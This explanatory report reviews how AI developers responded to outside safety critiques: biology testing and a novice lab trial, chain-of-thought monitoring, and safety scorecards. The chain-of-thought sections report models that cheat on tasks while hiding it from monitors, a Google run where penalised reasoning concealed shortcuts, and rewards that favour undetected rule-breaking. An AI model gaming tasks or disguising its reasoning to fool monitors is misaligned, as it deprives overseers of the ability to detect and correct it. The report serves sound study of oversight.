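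The companies have also put more effort into drawing out their models' abilities, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss on METR's advice. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on this and covers it again under hacking and manipulation. The report uses question-and-answer tests as additional evidence on biological and similar weapons, whereas the Gemini 2.5 Pro report offered little besides such tests. Outsiders now test some models too. SecureBio compared an unreleased OpenAI model, newer than GPT-5.4, with human experts and concluded that its potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

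There has been less progress on saying what result would count as dangerous:

- OpenAI set thresholds for its hacking tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had refused to publish its criteria for a High rating in biology when METR asked for them in 2025.
- Google explained in its Gemini 3 Pro report how it chose the attack scenarios it worries about, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain". In the Argon report it also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.
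- Anthropic relied for Claude Opus 4.6 on the employee survey that METR criticised, which offered no answer that would have shown a low risk of automated AI research.

Companies therefore did the opposite of what Stein-Perlman predicted. They paid for better tests but mostly did not write the few sentences that he thought would be easy. Those sentences would have made it harder for a company to release a model that got a bad result. A more respectable reason for leaving them out is that nobody yet knows how to estimate real danger from test scores. Reed and colleagues allowed for this by asking only for an indicative set of results that the company could revise later, a request that is harder to refuse on scientific grounds.

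### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A well-reported test may still not measure what matters. In a reply to Righetti, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, noted that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%. On BioLP-bench, they scored 17% and 7.1%. A more direct approach is to give novices a model and see what they can do in a laboratory. OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, but it used written tasks.

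*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger laboratory experiment, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

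The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a flattering one afterwards. It was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

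The main result is weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The range from the later analysis is more informative because it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. But newer models may help more, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

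The trial supports OpenAI's 2024 argument that practical skills are a real obstacle for novices. It also supports the critics' point that a company can't infer much about that obstacle from multiple-choice scores. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of three funders. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others helped design and run the trial, though the funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, by then at METR, was one of the two senior authors. The companies had supported the kind of evidence he wanted, but they released many models without waiting for it.

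### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

The second criticism concerns a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read to catch misbehaviour. If training lowers the model's score whenever this reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. Training will tend to favour this over not cheating if cheating still helps the model complete tasks.

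In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed its intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

That July, about forty researchers published a position paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as people from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, METR and universities. They argued that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable but fragile safety method. It works partly because models need to write things down to solve hard problems, and it could stop working if developers train the reasoning to look good or build models that reason without words. The researchers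 asked developers to measure how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

Anthropic did not claim that monitoring a model's written reasoning was reliable. In its paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints to the answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using them only about a quarter of the time. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) suggests that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

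OpenAI's researchers had recommended against penalising what models write in their reasoning, and Google now says it does not do this. But a company can penalise the reasoning without noticing, as Anthropic's correction to METR in 2025 suggested.

### Google's accidental experiment

On 13 October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed Google's finding that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant for shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, but had also applied to the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full report. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

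| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs in its solutions fairly indicate how many shortcuts it took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while its use of telltale words fell by 61%, so a monitor that searched for those words would have been especially easy to mislead. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

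The disclosure is good evidence for the critics' argument, and Google had little to gain by publishing it. Google presented the run as an example of why it already avoided such penalties, so the disclosure is not evidence that the critics changed its mind. Outsiders could not have discovered the mistake from the finished models.

Google was slower to measure how easily its models could disguise their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model in February 2026, because no one had yet created the test that revealed it.

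Leaving a model's reasoning unscored during training may also not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers a model that earns rewards for completing tasks and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns one extra point and getting caught loses ten, but the monitor catches only one violation in twenty, the average penalty is half a point, and the model gains more than it loses by breaking the rule. Training would then favour violations, along with any reasoning that makes them seem justified, even if nobody scores the reasoning. On this view, developers would have to change what they reward as well as what they penalise.

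### Whether company authors make the difference

Developers acted more on the advice about written reasoning than on the advice about test results. Company staff helped write the position paper that gave the advice on written reasoning, and some of them worked on the training and monitoring it covered, so they could follow their own recommendations. Their involvement also means that the paper is only partly outside criticism. OpenAI's researchers had reached its main conclusion before it was published, and companies may let their staff publish only advice they are willing to take.

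The content of the advice probably mattered more than who wrote it. Refraining from a penalty has few downsides for companies and preserves a tool they use to supervise their own models. Publishing which results would count as dangerous gives critics grounds to object to a release. Righetti and Stein-Perlman asked for this as outsiders, McCaslin and colleagues after consulting company experts, and METR as OpenAI's invited reviewer, but OpenAI did not publish its criteria for biology. It did begin publishing human baselines within months of Righetti's post, which he wrote in a personal capacity and without special access.

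Company staff do have one clear advantage in that they can see how a model was trained. Righetti could criticise OpenAI's biology tests using a public report and scores that other researchers had published. Only someone inside Google could have compared the two training runs. Readers know about the unmentioned shortcuts because Google chose to publish them.

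## Public scorecards of AI companies' safety

A scorecard rates several companies against the same criteria, so readers can see which lag behind and whether they improve between editions. The best evidence that public comparison changes what companies do comes from facial analysis software, an earlier technology. Scorecards of today's AI developers have persuaded companies to disclose more, but there is little evidence that they have changed how companies test or release models.

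### An audit of face analysis

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. They used pictures of members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December without naming any company, then published the names in February 2018.

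Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). For comparison, they added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
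|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so their changes count as acknowledged.

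The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit.

The companies may also have improved more on this test than in general, because the original study gave enough information to rebuild its set of photographs. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 16.97%. A later US government study tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and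 African-American faces than for white ones.

The study is still good evidence that naming several competitors at once can get a fault fixed. But outsiders could measure this fault, and fixing it gave the companies a better product to sell, so the audit was more like a report of a security flaw than a complaint about a safety framework. A frontier developer that wants a better safety grade may have to pay for expensive tests or give up some freedom to release models. Researchers also lack a good comparison group for judging the effect of today's main scorecards, because these cover nearly all the leading developers.

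### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their main models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. For example, a company can earn one point by disclosing how much computation it used in a model's final training run, and another by disclosing its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. As the second indicator is worded, even a hostile policy could earn the point, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a company is careful.

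| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents collected by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own search for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from information companies had not published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned about half their points from new information. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computation they had used. Others made easier disclosures, such as saying that they had not used human labour to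 create training data.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) offers unusually direct evidence that a scorecard influenced companies, because they made information public in reports they prepared for the index. Some also set up internal processes for answering its questions. The paper claims only that the index helped "in tandem with other interventions", which is fair, since governments were demanding more openness at the same time. Five of the 19 developers the researchers contacted did not submit a report, and they may well have been less open than the 14 that did.

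Wan and colleagues describe the lower average in 2025 as a reversal of this progress, but they had also changed the questions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had already said that later editions would revise the indicators as the technology changed. The 2025 edition merged some old indicators and added new ones, such as how companies acquire data and whether a model's training data overlaps with its tests. It also covered xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and xAI scored only 14.

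Comparing the same companies across both years removes the effect of the newcomers but not of the new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral, a French developer, 37. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. OpenAI and Meta submitted reports both times, so this can't explain their declines. The clearest example of a real decline in disclosure is AI21 Labs, which published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, when it had a new model to report on.

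Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for the kind of information the index covers before they buy. If so, customer demand explains some of the disclosure that the index appears to prompt.

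### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, tries to grade AI companies' safety in an index meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence covered 37 indicators, but each expert decided how much weight to give them. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

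The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
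| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell because of a difference of 0.03 points, which is too small to mean much. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so only the larger changes are worth interpreting. Meta had run more tests and published a more detailed safety framework. For the first time, xAI had not answered the survey, and the experts criticised it for Grok's sexualised images and for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Some of xAI's fall may reflect its failure to respond, since the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

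The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the company had dropped its best-known promise. The grade probably rose because the experts valued the new version's detail and its provision for outside review. A company that cared only about its grade would have had little reason to keep the promise.

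A company that dislikes its grade can also question the graders' impartiality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and the institute in 2025. Two of the indicators are whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. These facts make a low grade easier to dismiss, though they don't make the underlying evidence wrong.

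### Three recommendations from 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) included recommendations that it said companies could follow with "relatively modest effort". Later editions show how companies responded to three of them.

| Advice in July 2025 | Company | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results in model cards | xAI | Publishes results, but none on AI's ability to do AI research |
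| | Meta | Has run more tests, but none for manipulation |
| | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Little for the experts to assess |
| Publish a full safety framework | xAI | Has replaced its draft, but does not say who makes the decisions |
| | Z.ai, DeepSeek | No framework published |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven companies then graded | No plan that satisfied the experts |

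The index probably had little to do with xAI's progress. The company's own earlier promises, the rebukes over Grok 4 and California's SB 53 explain it better. SB 53 also gave Meta a reason to improve. Z.ai promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 but did not publish one, even after two reminders from the institute.

The Future of Life Institute's third recommendation asked for a plan "however imperfect", which was vague enough that a company could claim to have complied and its critics could deny it. In 2026 one expert called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", which sounds like what the institute had requested. But the same edition concluded that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy". By December 2025 the institute had already raised its demand to a credible plan, or a statement that the company did not intend to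 build such systems.

The institute also asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, and only Anthropic had done so by June 2026.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises openly available models. It argued that businesses using its models can fine-tune them and add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny help prevent this.

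The objection is partly valid. One indicator is whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. The institute has also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights at all. A company that thinks open release is safer for society will lose marks for acting on that belief.

But open weights don't explain most of Mistral's grade. Mistral had published no safety framework, did not answer the survey and performed poorly on safety benchmarks. Alibaba, which also releases open models, scored more than twice as high. Mistral's argument about customers' controls also applies only to customers who want them, not to the kind of attacker OpenAI considered when it tested gpt-oss.

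A company that releases its models' weights may still disclose little about itself. Mistral was among the lowest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, even though the index generally scored developers of open models higher than their competitors. Because that index has a different purpose and different authors, it is useful evidence that Mistral's low safety grade was not simply a penalty for open release.

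### The end of AI Lab Watch

A public scorecard can depend heavily on one person. Zach Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in April 2024 and wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that it was unfunded, had no affiliation and "is just me". He replaced the scores with a new set in 2025, but said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

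Stein-Perlman has not updated AI Lab Watch since September 2025 and does not appear to have given a reason. In his last newsletter that month, he covered companies' lobbying and argued that strong regulation was "not on the table". According to his later profile, AI Lab Watch is past work and he now researches opportunities for donors.

The gap affects other scorecards too. The Future of Life Institute had used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and now has to add newer papers itself. It also takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings. Agreement between scorecards that share material is weaker confirmation than it appears.

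### Disclosure or conduct

The institute sees companies' growing cooperation as a sign of influence. Its press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the five survey responses "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. The institute's head, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care". Participation suggests that companies care how they look, but answering the survey can itself improve a grade, and no company is known to have confirmed that the questions changed a decision.

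The effect of scorecards on conduct is harder to show, partly because scorecards rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. The institute cannot check most of those claims. A company could therefore improve its grade by describing for the first time a practice it had followed for years, or lose marks by not disclosing good work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem because it is presented only as a measure of disclosure.

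Companies went backwards on one expensive practice, running trials to test whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only such trials. A year later it found that no company had run one on the main model being assessed, although several had supported the joint laboratory study with 153 novices. The earlier praise was evidently not enough to make the trials routine. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ between the last two editions.

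Some changes the experts wanted did follow the July 2026 edition. The experts had complained that almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed, and had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of internal models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators. But the Hugging Face intrusion and Jacob Coxon's resignation explain these steps much better than the grades do.

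The part of the AI Safety Index that uses public benchmarks is the closest equivalent to the face-analysis audit, because outsiders can rerun those tests on a later model. A company can respond to a bad result by improving the model, whereas it can't learn what to fix first from an overall grade based on 37 indicators. However, the experts warned that serious harms to users had occurred despite good benchmark scores. A company can also train a model to do well on a known test, so even a large improvement would need checking with questions the company had not seen.
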